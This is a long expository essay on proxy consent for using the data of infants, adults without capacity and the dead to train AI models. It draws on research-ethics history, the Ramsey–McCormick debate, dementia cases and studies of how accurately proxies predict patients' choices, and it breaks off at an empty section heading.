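# Proxy consent for using the data of children, adults without mental capacity and the dead

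## What consent does and when someone else may give it

Proxy consent is permission that one person gives on behalf of another who cannot give it. Parents give it before a surgeon operates on their child, and a daughter with power of attorney may give it for a father with advanced dementia. Lawyers and ethicists call the person who gives it the proxy, though American research ethics mostly uses "surrogate". The practice grew up around medical treatment and experiments. The question of who may consent for someone else now also arises with data, because companies and universities train artificial intelligence (AI) models on photographs, recordings, messages and health records, and some of the people in those records are infants, have lost the ability to decide, or are dead.

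Suppose a mother films her ten-month-old son and posts the clip on a public video site for his grandparents. Two years later, a company copies it along with millions of others to train a model that generates video. Who could have permitted that? The boy is the data subject, the person the data are about, but he could not. His mother agreed to the site's terms, but the company never asked her for permission. His father also has parental authority but uploaded nothing. The boy will be able to form his own view in perhaps twelve years, long after the company has finished training.

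### What a permission does

People can release others from many of the duties owed to them. A surgeon who cuts someone open commits an assault unless the patient has agreed, and a friend who reads a diary does wrong unless its writer handed it over. *Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) describes permissive consent as releasing people from duties, which amounts to waiving a claim against them.

In the case of the video, the claim is the boy's, so a parent who consents waives someone else's claim. The waiver also covers only what its terms permit. Dougherty lists, as an open question about consent, what determines which actions a person has permitted, and disputes about data are often entirely about this. The mother permitted the grandparents to watch the video, and it would take a good deal of argument to show that she also permitted a company to use it for a video generator.

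A waiver counts only if certain conditions are met, usually information (the person giving it has been told what matters, such as who will do what and at what risk), understanding (they have taken it in), voluntariness (nobody has forced or improperly induced them) and capacity. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. Someone can therefore have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. A nine-year-old, for example, can decide whether a friend may film her but not whether to license the footage. Lists of the conditions vary in length, though the number matters little. The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* gives seven elements, taken from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, with competence and voluntariness as preconditions and an act of authorisation at the end.

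Capacity differs in practice from the other conditions for consent, because a researcher can correct a bad explanation or stop applying pressure but cannot give a ten-month-old capacity. When a patient lacks capacity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, other rules in a similar spirit delegate consent "authority" to the patient's advance directive (instructions recorded while the person could still decide) or to a proxy. The entry itself puts "authority" in quotation marks, which seems right, since the proxy never owned the claim.

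When a proxy consents, the other conditions for consent apply to the proxy. In November 1949 the superintendent of the Fernald School, a state institution in Massachusetts, wrote to parents about a project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The institute's scientists were using radioactive materials in nutrition studies, to learn how the body takes up iron and calcium from food and whether compounds in cereals interfere. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a US government panel of the 1990s, reprinted the accompanying consent form. It has blanks for the child's name, a signature, a witness and the signer's relationship to the child, and it gives permission for "the project mentioned in your letter". It has no line for the procedure or the risks. The right person signed, but whether that person's consent was informed depended entirely on the letter.

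### How research ethics came to accept proxies

The best-known early code on research with people did not provide for anyone to consent on another person's behalf. In August 1947 three American judges at Nuremberg gave judgment on 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians, over experiments on concentration camp prisoners. They set out ten principles for experiments on people, which later writers named *The Nuremberg Code*. Under the first, the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential", and the subject should have legal capacity, free choice and enough knowledge to decide. The judges left out a provision for guardians that had appeared in an earlier draft. Weindling (2015), in *The Nuremberg Trials and Their Legacy for the Rights of Patients*, reports that Leo Alexander, a neurologist who advised the prosecution, wanted researchers working with mentally ill patients to get consent from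 the next of kin or guardian, and from the patient as well where possible. The judges did add a right for the subject to stop the experiment, which neither Alexander nor the prosecution's other medical expert had proposed, as Shuster (1997), in *Fifty Years Later*, shows from the trial record. Read literally, the Code excludes most children from research, which Kopelman, in *Children as research subjects* (2000), calls unreasonably restrictive.

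Physicians took a different approach in the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964). For research with no therapeutic purpose, it requires the subject's free consent and adds that if the subject is "legally incompetent, the consent of the legal guardian should ...". The subject or guardian may withdraw at any time. The next clause seems to conflict with guardian consent, though, because it asks that the subject be in a state "to exercise fully his power of choice", which no infant is. Kopelman reads the Declaration as ruling out non-therapeutic research on people who do not consent themselves, and the 1964 wording allows that reading.

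The *Belmont Report* (1979), by a US government commission, gives the fullest account of the proxy's role. It derives two duties from respect for persons: to honour the choices of people who can choose, and to protect people whose autonomy is diminished. Under the second duty, researchers seek a third party's permission "in order to protect the subjects from harm", and should choose someone likely to understand the subject's situation and act in the subject's best interest. The proxy should be able to observe the research as it proceeds and withdraw the subject. Researchers should also respect the subject's own objections, unless the research offers a therapy that is unavailable elsewhere. An earlier report, *Research Involving Children* (1977), explains why the commission did not limit research to competent adults. Doing so would leave doctors without tested treatments for children, and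 children would go on receiving accepted practices that nobody had checked and that might be harming them.

These texts have limited reach. Shuster notes that no nation has adopted the whole Nuremberg Code as law. The current *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) covers research on identifiable human data, but only medical research, so it does not apply to a company that trains a video generator on home videos. The texts matter here because they contain some of the most careful thinking available about who may consent for whom.

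### Not yet, no longer, never again

A parent who decides for a small child stands in for someone who will eventually take over the decision but has no settled values yet for the parent to consult. In *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) distinguish this from deciding for oneself and from deciding for an adult who used to be autonomous. They write that parents can observe and interpret a child's needs but lack the first-person knowledge on which an adult patient's authority rests. Much of the parent's job is therefore to look after the child's welfare and avoid closing off choices the child may later want to make. Older children can assent, which means agreeing, without legal force, after an explanation suited to their age. When they grow up, whoever holds the data can ask them again, which researchers call re-consent.

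Unlike a young child, an adult who has lost capacity has a history of choices that a proxy can consult. If a woman with dementia spent forty years refusing to have her photograph taken, her proxy's task is largely to report what she would have wanted. Ethicists call this substituted judgment and distinguish it from the best interests standard, which means choosing what is best for the person overall. An adult who has had a profound intellectual disability since birth has left no such record, so the proxy has to judge their best interests, as a parent does for a child, but without expecting them to take over the decisions later. Other people lose capacity for only a week, through delirium or a head injury. The Belmont Report calls for judgments that someone lacks autonomy to be re-evaluated from time to time, which gives a proxy good reason to put off any decision that can wait.

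The dead can no longer decide, object or benefit, but a proxy can still protect the wishes they expressed while alive, their reputation, and the privacy of living relatives, because the same records may contain details of the relatives' lives and genes. The proxy is often one of those relatives, so the interests of the dead and the living are hard to separate. Withholding data because the dead did not consent can also do harm. Weindling, who has helped to identify at least 15,500 victims of coerced Nazi research, describes a "Catch 22" in which archives withhold the victims' records because the victims have not consented, but nobody can identify the victims without the records. He thinks this shields the perpetrators.

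### Permitting, refusing, withdrawing, advising

"Having the say" over someone's data involves at least four separate powers, which different people can hold.

Giving permission waives a claim, so that an act that would have been a wrong no longer is one. Refusing leaves the claim in place. The rules on research and treatment treat these as separate powers, and a person may have one without the other. Under the Belmont principles, a patient with dementia who pushes the researcher's hand away has refused, and researchers must normally respect the refusal, even though the same patient could not have given valid permission. In English medical law, a child under 16 with enough maturity and understanding, known as Gillick competent, can validly consent to treatment. But as Allen and colleagues point out, parents or courts may override such a child's refusal if they judge the treatment to be in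 the child's best interests.

Withdrawing consent ends a permission that was valid when it was given. The 1964 Declaration refers to withdrawing permission "for research to be continued", which prevents further injections but does not undo earlier ones. It is much less obvious what stopping involves when the research uses data.

Advising is the weakest of the four. A sister who tells a research team what her unconscious brother would have thought has given evidence, which the team or an ethics committee may weigh and then decide otherwise. Problems arise when an organisation reports advice as consent ("we consulted the family") or a chance to refuse as permission. If a company's website has an opt-out form and the mother of the boy in the video never finds it, she has not given permission. The company may have another legal ground for using the clip, since data protection law recognises several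 besides consent, but then it should name that ground.

### What happens to the clip in training

Training starts with collecting data. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and downloads what is there, fetches the clip; in other projects a company buys an archive or a hospital exports its scans. Engineers then store the collection on many machines and often pass it to other organisations, so if the mother takes the clip off the video site, the other copies remain. Next, software removes duplicates and damaged files, cuts the clip into short pieces, attaches a caption such as "baby stands up holding a table", and turns the result into numbers. Up to this point, an engineer who knew which clip to look for could still find it and delete it.

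The fourth stage is the adjustment of the weights. A model is, physically, a very long list of numbers, its weights, and a large model has billions of them. For a video generator, the training software typically adds random noise to a clip, runs the model to estimate what the noise was, and measures the error. Call that error L. The software then moves every weight w a small step in the direction that reduces L:

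new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

η is a small number that sets the size of the step, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. The software repeats the step many times with other clips. The company then releases the model, either as an online service or as a file of weights that anyone can download, copy and train further.

If the clip were only stored in a folder, the folder's owner could delete it. Training instead spreads the clip's effect across all the model's weights as tiny changes. Nobody can simply subtract these changes, because the software calculated every later step from weights that the clip had already altered. The sure way to remove its effect is to train again without the clip. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, conclude that people can give consent at a definite moment but cannot withdraw it in the same way. They add that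 companies which deploy a model often have no access to the original data, so they cannot trace the people in it to ask them again. This is a problem for re-consent, which depends on somebody being able to find the child.

Training also serves many purposes at once. A hospital keeps an infant's chart to treat the infant. A video model trained on the coffee-table clip could help make a children's film, a nappy advertisement or fake footage of a real toddler, and the company does not know which when it trains the model. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who agrees to audiobook narration, after which the same model could produce political endorsements in the actor's voice. They hold that informed consent becomes impossible under these conditions. That is probably too strong for adults deciding about themselves, since biobank donors knowingly leave tissue for studies that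 nobody has designed yet. The argument is more persuasive about proxies. A man may accept open-ended uses of his own voice, but it is harder to see what entitles him to accept them for his son's.

The benefits go mostly to other people, and the history of proxy consent gives some reason for caution about this. At the Willowbrook State School in New York, Saul Krugman deliberately exposed newly admitted children to the hepatitis virus. ACHRE reprints his defence that the children would have caught the virus there anyway, that the special unit protected them from other infections, that the illness would probably be mild and leave them immune, and that he took only children whose parents had given informed consent. Stephen Goldby, writing in *The Lancet*, asked whether it could be right to experiment on a child "when no benefit can result to that individual", and the journal's editors came to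 agree with him. Parental consent does not answer Goldby's objection. If a parent's authority exists to protect the child, it is not obvious that it extends to letting the child be used for the benefit of others.

Training a model on a home video doesn't infect anyone, so the comparison is unfair to that extent. The boy may even benefit a little as a member of a class, in the way the 1977 commission had in mind, if models trained on infants get better at recognising infant illness. So the argument for letting his parents consent depends on the risk to him being very small. That risk depends partly on whether anyone could extract his clip, or something close to it, from the finished model, which researchers can measure.

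## The standards a proxy should decide by

If the video company had written to the boy's mother before it copied the clip, she would have had to choose whether to go by what he would want, what is good for him, or perhaps just what seemed reasonable to her. Doctors, judges and philosophers have worked on the same problem for hospital patients. They usually rank the standards, and a proxy moves down to the next one only when the one above gives no answer.

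### The usual order

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a well-known order for these standards in *Deciding for Others* (1989). In their view, the proxy should follow the person's own instructions first, then substituted judgment, and turn to best interests only if nobody knows enough about the person or the person never had capacity.

This order rests on the view that a person's autonomy matters more than her welfare. A competent adult may refuse a treatment that would do her good, and her doctors have to accept her refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls this order orthodox and explains that its defenders think autonomy should still take priority after she loses capacity, provided somebody can work out what she would have decided.

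When a proxy can't follow a person's instructions, it is most often because the person left none. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, point out that many people never complete an advance directive, and that no directive, however detailed, covers every situation. They were writing about treatments such as ventilators and antibiotics, but the same gap affects decisions about data. A directive on feeding tubes doesn't help a proxy decide whether to give a laboratory the person's old voicemails.

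Substituted judgment depends on a person's past, and Byrne (1979) writes in *Non-Therapeutic Experimentation on Children* that a young child "has no history as a moral agent". Allen and colleagues allow that young children may still have well-considered wishes. The gap between the standards is narrower for some people than the ranking implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a child, or an adult with a mild intellectual disability, who cannot weigh up a treatment but cares deeply about painting or dancing, and a proxy can build on that. A six-year-old who hides whenever a phone comes out likewise shows her parents a dislike they can take into account. That dislike can't settle everything, though, since someone who has never had capacity may want something that would wreck the rest of what she cares about. A ten-month-old gives a proxy no such starting point.

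The remaining standard is best interests, which a proxy can apply to anyone. Courts have usually interpreted it in general terms, as comfort, freedom from pain and the development of a person's abilities. Training a video generator on the boy's clip gives him none of these, and training a model to recognise infant epilepsy doesn't directly give him any of them either, unless he develops the condition. If every parent applied the standard strictly, they would all refuse both requests, and nobody would have infants' data for building tools that help infants. But parents don't follow so strict a rule in ordinary life. They take babies to weddings the babies won't enjoy, for the grandparents' sake, and nobody thinks this is a betrayal. In the 1970s two theologians argued about how far parents' freedom to make such choices extends.

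### Ramsey and McCormick

Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian at Princeton, took the strict side in *The Patient as Person* (1970). He began with adults, arguing that a subject's free and informed agreement makes the subject and the investigator joint adventurers in a common cause, and that without it the subject is merely material. Byrne reports one exception, that a doctor may assume people consent to rescue when they are in extreme danger and cannot speak.

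Ramsey argued that a child cannot volunteer for an experiment, so adults may enter a child in one only where other remedies have failed against a grave illness and the untested one might help that same child. In his view, a parent who goes further treats the child as an adult who has volunteered. He called presuming the child's agreement "a violent and a false presumption". His objection did not depend on harm, because Anglo-American law protects people against unwanted touching even when it does no damage, and he held that children have the same protection.

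*Research Involving Children*, the 1977 commission's report, quotes Ramsey's later concession that there might be powerful moral reasons for research on children who cannot understand it. He thought both doing the research and not doing it would then be wrong, and his advice was to "sin bravely" and not do the research.

Richard McCormick, a Jesuit moral theologian, answered him in 1974. McCormick (1975), in *Notes on Moral Theology*, restated the argument, which runs roughly like this:

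1. Everyone accepts that parents may consent to their child's medical treatment.
2. Their consent is valid because it is a reasonable guess at what the child would choose. The child would choose life and health because he ought to, these being goods for any human being.
3. People ought to choose some other things too. We owe certain small contributions to one another simply as members of the human community, when they carry no discernible risk, discomfort or inconvenience and offer real hope of general benefit.
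4. So a parent may presume that the child would choose to make these contributions, and may consent for him.

McCormick meant the third step narrowly, to cover everybody's fair share, which he distinguished from charity. Byrne explains that once an experiment carried risk or real discomfort, no amount of benefit to others would let a parent presume consent.

William May, another theologian, rejected the second step. He argued that an infant is not a moral agent and has no duties, so "he ought to choose health" cannot be why parents may consent to his medical treatment. They may do so because he is in need and they are able to help. That reason does not cover an experiment on a healthy baby, who needs nothing from it. *On children and proxy consent* (1978) develops Ramsey's similar suggestion that the "language of need" should replace the language of consent. It bases a theory of parenthood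 on the child's autonomy and on what John Rawls called primary goods, which are things a person has reason to want whatever else they want.

McCormick had two replies to Ramsey. He could drop the claim that infants have duties and instead model what we may do with them on what people who do have duties ought to accept. He also argued that if any touch that doesn't benefit the child is forbidden, researchers would be barred from swabbing a baby's cheek or weighing a baby, which most people he had talked to found absurd.

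The swab example is a good argument against Ramsey, but it doesn't justify presumed consent. Ramsey pointed out that if "he ought to" implies "he would consent", then anyone may enrol unwilling adults too, since plenty of adults ought to volunteer and don't. *Research Involving Children* adds that McCormick's reasoning makes the parent's signature pointless, because if the child's duty justifies the experiment, it does so whether or not a parent agrees. Both objections seem right, and they leave McCormick with a claim about duty, that a community may ask very small things of its members, including those who can't answer. That is a respectable position, but it shouldn't be called consent.

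### The same argument about data

A company can train on the boy's clip without touching him, so Ramsey's objection may at first seem not to apply. People at the time tended to regard reusing information as harmless. In 1963 Britain's Medical Research Council opposed procedures on under-12s purely for research, but accepted the use of information that doctors gained incidentally while treating the child. The 1977 commission likewise preferred using blood left over from a diagnosis to taking a fresh sample.

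Ramsey's case rested partly on touching, but he also appealed to each person's right to decide how far to share themselves with others, including "the timing and the nature of any such sharing". That right covers a home video at least as well as a cheek swab. *Research Involving Children* quotes an author who held that "children can be wronged, without being harmed". A person whose recordings a stranger copies without causing them trouble or injury may be the clearest example.

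One of the commission's replies to Ramsey is also weaker for data. Ramsey had objected that research uses children merely as means. The commission answered that an army uses a conscript as a means but not *merely* as one, because his officers may not do whatever they like with him, and that the same is true of a child in a study. This reply holds for a hospital that trains one diagnostic model under a protocol. It applies much less to a company that releases a general video model for anyone to download, since no one then controls how people use what the model learned.

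McCormick's test gives different results for different projects. Training a model on the boy's data causes him no discomfort or inconvenience, so it meets that condition better than the swab does. McCormick's other conditions are harder to meet. A finding of "no discernible risk" gives little assurance when the risk depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. A parent who posted a child's voice in 2012 could not have discerned that strangers would one day be able to clone it from a short sample. The use must also offer hope of general benefit of a kind that everyone owes everyone. A model that detects infant seizures plausibly qualifies, but it would be odd to say that a baby owes humanity a contribution to a tool for making nappy advertisements.

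Byrne rejected presumed consent, but thought parents could allow a harmless procedure when the child plainly doesn't mind, because a child "usually makes it clear" whether he wants to be touched. This works for a swab, because the baby can turn his head away and the nurse can stop. But a baby doesn't notice software copying a file, so his calm isn't evidence that he doesn't mind. William Bartholome told the commission that research could be good for children from about five as moral education, with parents taking part alongside them. A seven-year-old who chooses to record her reading for a speech project might well learn something about helping others, but this argument doesn't justify using a clip of a baby that a crawler collected, because the baby learns nothing from it.

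Stephen Toulmin asked whether the child, if he could understand, could reasonably object. Victor Worsfold asked whether the child, once his reason had developed, would agree that his parents had done the best thing for him. The commission answered that somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and that the lack of a reasonable objection is at most a necessary condition. Someone may have no good reason to refuse to lend an umbrella, for example, but the borrower still has to ask. Worsfold's version has an advantage with data, because somebody can eventually put the question to the person it concerns.

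### A ceiling on risk

For policy, the commission limited how much risk a parent may accept instead of requiring that research benefit the child. It defined minimal risk as the probability and magnitude of harm that healthy children normally encounter in daily life or in routine medical or psychological examinations. A parent may give permission for research that poses no more than minimal risk, with the child's assent if the child is old enough. Riskier research generally has to offer the child a possible benefit, but the commission allowed a "minor increase" over minimal risk for research into a disorder the child already has. US regulators later based their categories of child research on this scheme.

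This standard abandons the fiction that a parent's decision expresses the child's own wishes. Most of the commissioners treated permission as part of a parent's job of running a child's life. Parents let children ski and play contact sports, which are riskier than a questionnaire and of doubtful benefit, so forbidding the questionnaire seemed artificial. H. Tristram Engelhardt had argued to the commission that infants have no autonomy to respect, only a body and mind to protect, and the ceiling on risk fits that view well.

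The first critics were members of the commission. Robert Cooke, a paediatrician, dissented from the "minor increase" because no guidelines or examples defined "minor", so each review board would draw its own line. He also thought the only principle behind the increase was usefulness to others. Another commissioner, Robert Turtle, objected that it singled out sick children for risks that would bring them no benefit. The majority's own staff chapter, in its comments on Engelhardt and the philosopher Robert Veatch, raises the deeper problem that minimal risk looks like an arbitrary place to stop without further argument. If benefit to others can justify a small risk to a child, a very large benefit ought to justify a slightly larger one.

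The comparison with daily life also leaves unclear whose daily life is meant. The commission wrote "healthy children", but the later federal definition of minimal risk left those words out. A board could then reason that a child who lives with danger or constant medical procedures may be exposed to more risk in research too, which is backwards. The comparison is also based on the risks children do face, whether or not they should face them. This matters a great deal for data, because if most parents post their children's faces publicly, that exposure becomes a normal part of childhood and the limit on acceptable risk rises.

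Under the commission's *Research Involving Children*, research that gathers information harmful if disclosed can count as minimal risk only if the researchers can keep that information confidential. If they will share it with institutions that may use it against the children, the risk is always more than minimal. A hospital that trains a model on scans and keeps the model in house can apply these rules. If anyone may download the model's weights, confidentiality depends on whether somebody can recover a child's record from them.

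The skiing comparison is slightly misleading, though. A parent can see a broken leg, and it usually heals within months, but a leaked recording of a child's breakdown at school may surface when the child is nineteen, in a job application or a custody case. Review boards also look at one project at a time. A hundred projects, each under the ceiling, may together expose a child to more risk than any board would have approved, and the boards have no obvious way to notice.

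### Whether training closes off the boy's future

In a 1980 essay, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described rights that a child cannot use yet but that adults must keep for him in trust. For example, a two-month-old cannot walk down the street, but someone who cut off his legs would already have violated his right to do so as an adult. Feinberg called these rights, taken together, the child's right to an open future. Parents must steer a child, but they shouldn't make choices that close off important options before he grows up.

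A model trained on the clip won't stop the boy from choosing his own career or religion. His parents' permission does close one small option, the choice about this use of the clip, because he cannot later remove it from the model's weights. But parents close off options of that size all the time, for example by choosing a child's name and home town, and no upbringing could keep every option open. The right only has force if it protects options that matter to a person's life.

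Being unknown is one of these. A single clip of a child among millions probably doesn't threaten it. But some parents have published hundreds of hours of their child under his own name, enough for a model to reproduce his face and voice on request. At eighteen he may want to be unknown and no longer have that choice. A health record that reveals an inherited illness raises the same problem if people can extract it from the model. So Feinberg's argument counts heavily against some uses of children's data and hardly at all against others, depending on how recognisable the child is afterwards.

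Data can be stored until a child is old enough to decide about their use, a possibility the 1970s debate had no reason to consider. Ramsey's critics could say that research on newborns needs newborns, and that a man of thirty cannot volunteer to have been studied as a baby. But if a hospital stores an infant's scans and asks him at eighteen, the choice stays open to him. While the hospital waits, children who fall ill would go without whatever help a model trained on the scans could have given them, which is a serious harm if the disease kills infants. Delaying a video generator does almost no harm, so it is hard to see why a parent shouldn't wait.

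### Earlier wishes and a changed person

Adults with dementia have past values that a proxy could follow, but those values may no longer fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who prizes her intellect and writes that nobody should prolong her life if she develops dementia. She then gets Alzheimer's disease, forgets she ever cared about this, and enjoys gardening and music.

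Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that her earlier wish should govern. He distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether what a person values comes about, whether or not she feels it. Experiential interests expire, so there's no point in buying someone dolls at eighty because she loved them at six. Critical interests can outlast a person's life, so if a sailor wanted his wooden boat preserved, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake after he has died. The woman's horror of a life without her intellect is a critical interest. Dworkin held that it is still hers although she can no longer take an interest in it, and that once she has lost the capacity for autonomy altogether, she can form no new interests with the authority to replace it.

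Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, had argued the reverse in 1986. She argued that a decision made today can only affect the patient from today on, and that patient likes her garden. Leaving her old wishes unmet is regrettable, but it doesn't harm her now, because she no longer cares about them. Dresser added that after drastic psychological change the patient may not be the same person, in which case the earlier woman has no more right to decide for her than a stranger would. She also suspected that proxies who appeal to a patient's former values find it easy to slip in other people's interests.

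Several philosophers take positions between these views, mostly by asking how much capacity a patient must keep for her present wishes to count. Seana Shiffrin requires little, arguing that if the patient can still exercise a will over her own experience, others should protect that. Agnieszka Jaworska asks whether the patient still values things, such as her family, even if she is too confused to act on those values. When someone has ceased to be a person at all, Buchanan and Brock give the earlier self "something like a property right" over what happens to the one who remains.

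Most of this disagreement comes from examples about dying, where honouring the earlier wish means the present patient dies. Decisions about data usually have different stakes. If a man wrote in 2015 that no one should ever use his recordings, and he now has dementia, keeping them out of a training set does him no harm he can feel. Dresser's objection has little force here, and the man's refusal should stand. The hard case is one where he consented earlier but is distressed now. Suppose he signed up years ago to record his speech every month until he died, and he now cries when the researcher switches on the microphone. Dworkin's view would favour continuing, or at least make it hard to justify stopping. Dresser and Shiffrin would stop, and so would most people who had to watch. Jaworska's principle that a weighty present interest overrides a fairly minor earlier one explains why, since few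 people build their lives around a speech study.

### One request, several answers

Ruth, an invented care home resident, is 84 and has moderate Alzheimer's disease. For two years a volunteer has recorded a weekly chat with her, to cheer her up and to help staff learn about her life. A university team asks for the recordings to train a model that estimates from speech whether someone is developing dementia. Ruth's son Daniel is her proxy, and in this example the law lets him decide. Ruth gave blood for thirty years. She was also private. She kept her number out of the phone book and disliked hearing her own voice on tape, though she now laughs when the volunteer plays it back.

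Her advance directive covers resuscitation and says that doctors may use her body for teaching. She was writing about her corpse in an anatomy room, and Daniel has no reason to think she also meant recordings of her conversations. If she had written "no recordings", he could follow that, but the directive doesn't mention them, so he has to go on to the next standard.

Under substituted judgment, Daniel asks what Ruth would have said to this particular request. Her blood donations suggest she would help strangers if it was little trouble to her, but her unlisted number suggests she would hate to think of people listening to her. Her answer might depend on the terms. She might well have agreed if the team converted the audio into measurements of pauses and pitch, deleted the originals and kept the model inside the university. She almost certainly would not have agreed to a commercial partner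 getting the raw audio, since the chats include what she thinks of her daughter-in-law. So Daniel's answer is yes, on those conditions, and he should put them in writing.

The best interests standard gives a different result. Ruth already has her diagnosis, and the model will do nothing for her. Since there is some chance of a leak and no benefit to her, on the generic reading Daniel should refuse even the careful version. He could argue for a richer reading, on which Ruth's interests include having the things she cares about happen, but then he would again be asking what Ruth values, and the two standards would be nearly the same.

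Under a ceiling like the commission's, Daniel could permit the careful version without showing that it benefits Ruth or that she would have wanted it, because the risk is small, the research concerns her own condition, and she shows no objection. The ceiling would rule out the commercial version if the audio might reach, say, an insurer. McCormick's argument about children, applied to Ruth, leads to about the same conclusions. Ramsey's would require Daniel to refuse on any terms, because Ruth cannot join the project as a partner and it offers her nothing.

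On Dworkin's view, her laughter has no bearing on an interest in privacy that she held for sixty years, while on Dresser's it is the best available evidence about the woman who now exists. But the laughter shows that she enjoys the playback, which training a model doesn't give her. Dresser's view therefore gives Daniel a good reason to let the weekly chats continue, but hardly any reason to allow or refuse the university's use of her data to train a model.

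If Ruth had been born with a profound intellectual disability and had never formed a view about privacy or strangers, substituted judgment would not apply. Daniel would have to choose between a standard that forbids the use and a ceiling that allows it, and learning more about her could not help him decide. In the original case, where Ruth gave blood, the answer depends on whether he has correctly judged what his mother would want. Shalowitz and colleagues report that in studies of hypothetical medical choices, proxies predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68 per cent of the time.

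## How accurately proxies predict a person's choices

Researchers can't check a proxy's prediction against the wishes of someone who is unconscious, so they run the test on people who can still answer. They describe an imaginary illness to a patient and record what treatment she would want, then separately ask her likely proxy to predict her answer. In one case, the patient has spent months in a coma after a stroke, can't breathe without a machine and probably won't wake up, and the question is whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped. Proxies scored 68 per cent, but most of the questions had two possible answers, so guessing would have got about half of them right.

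Shalowitz and colleagues took their figure from a review of 16 such studies, in which 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies gave 19,526 paired answers about 151 cases. More than 90 per cent of the cases involved treatment to save or sustain life. Proxies chosen by the patients were no more accurate than the next of kin whom state law would have appointed, and pairs who had discussed treatment beforehand did no better than pairs who hadn't. In several studies doctors were less accurate than families.

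Talking with the patient may help proxies more than that result suggests. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies that covered dementia and similar conditions, and found a median accuracy of 71 per cent. Proxies who had discussed the patient's wishes predicted them noticeably better in two of the studies, with 50 and 300 pairs, but not in a third with 2,750 pairs. In another study, proxies did better after listening to the patient talk through her values with a researcher. Perhaps specific conversations teach proxies more than vague ones, but nobody has tested that properly.

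A proxy's knowledge of a person's wishes can also go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

### When agreement is mostly luck

Joining a medical trial is more like giving up one's data than accepting a ventilator is, because the benefit goes largely to other people. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, compared decisions about research with decisions about treatment by interviewing 200 pairs of patients and proxies in a Michigan emergency department. The patients, whose average age was 46, had not come in with strokes. Each patient imagined having a stroke and made four choices, and the proxy then faced the same four.

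The first choice was between the standard clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and the second was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot. The third was between the drug and a trial that would assign patients to the standard or the experimental treatment with equal odds. The fourth was between the drug and an "adaptive" version of the same trial, which would assign more patients to whichever treatment was doing better as results came in.

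| Choice | Patients who said yes | Proxy and patient agreed | Score for always giving the patients' commoner answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, rather than nothing | 97.5% | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Clot removal, rather than drug | 9.5% | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Ordinary trial, rather than drug | 21.5% | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive trial, rather than drug | 58% | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

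Bryant and colleagues conclude that proxies predict treatment choices well and research choices less well. The agreement rates alone support this, but a stranger who always gave the more common answer would have been right more often than the proxies on all four questions.

For the ordinary trial, patient and proxy both refused in 139 of 200 pairs and both accepted in 9, so they agreed 74 per cent of the time. In 34 pairs the patient wanted the trial and the proxy refused it, and in 18 the patient refused and the proxy accepted. Altogether, 157 patients (78.5 per cent) refused, so always guessing "no" would have been right nine more times than the proxies were. Guessing this way requires knowing which answer is more common, which is easy enough for a proven drug but would have been hard for the adaptive trial.

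Cohen's kappa, the statistic in the last column, measures how far two people agree beyond what luck would produce. It sets the agreement researchers observe, p_o, against the agreement they would expect, p_e, if the two people's answers had nothing to do with each other:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Patients accepted the ordinary trial 21.5 per cent of the time and proxies 13.5 per cent. If their answers were unrelated, both would accept in 0.215 × 0.135 = 2.9 per cent of pairs and both would refuse in 0.785 × 0.865 = 67.9 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 70.8 per cent. Proxies and patients actually agreed in 74 per cent of pairs, so kappa is (0.740 − 0.708) / (1 − 0.708) = 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

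Bryant and colleagues think kappa is unfair to their proxies and prefer another statistic, AC1. When nearly everybody gives the same answer, chance alone produces so much agreement that even a very accurate proxy gets a low kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. AC1 corrects much less for chance in such cases and gives 0.63 for the ordinary trial and 0.96 for the drug. Their objection is reasonable if a hospital wants to know how often a proxy's answer will match the patient's, but kappa is the better guide to whether the proxy contributes any knowledge of the particular patient. The comparison with a fixed guess, which doesn't suffer from the paradox, supports the same conclusion as kappa.

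Proxies were least accurate for patients who gave unusual answers. Five patients would have refused the clot-dissolving drug, and proxies predicted this for one of them. Of the 43 who wanted the ordinary trial, proxies would have enrolled nine. This is a serious weakness in proxy consent, because someone who wants what most people want would usually get it without a proxy.

The proxies overestimated their accuracy. On a scale up to 10, their average certainty that the patient had chosen the same way was 8.4 for the drug and 7.5 for the adaptive trial, where they matched less than half the time. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) found similar overconfidence in couples, using answers from 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over. More than 80 per cent felt they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather or very well, but the share who were right ranged from 35 to 81 per cent,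 depending on the wish. The more confident partners were somewhat more accurate, so a proxy's confidence is some evidence of accuracy, but much weaker evidence than the proxy thinks.

### Which way proxies err

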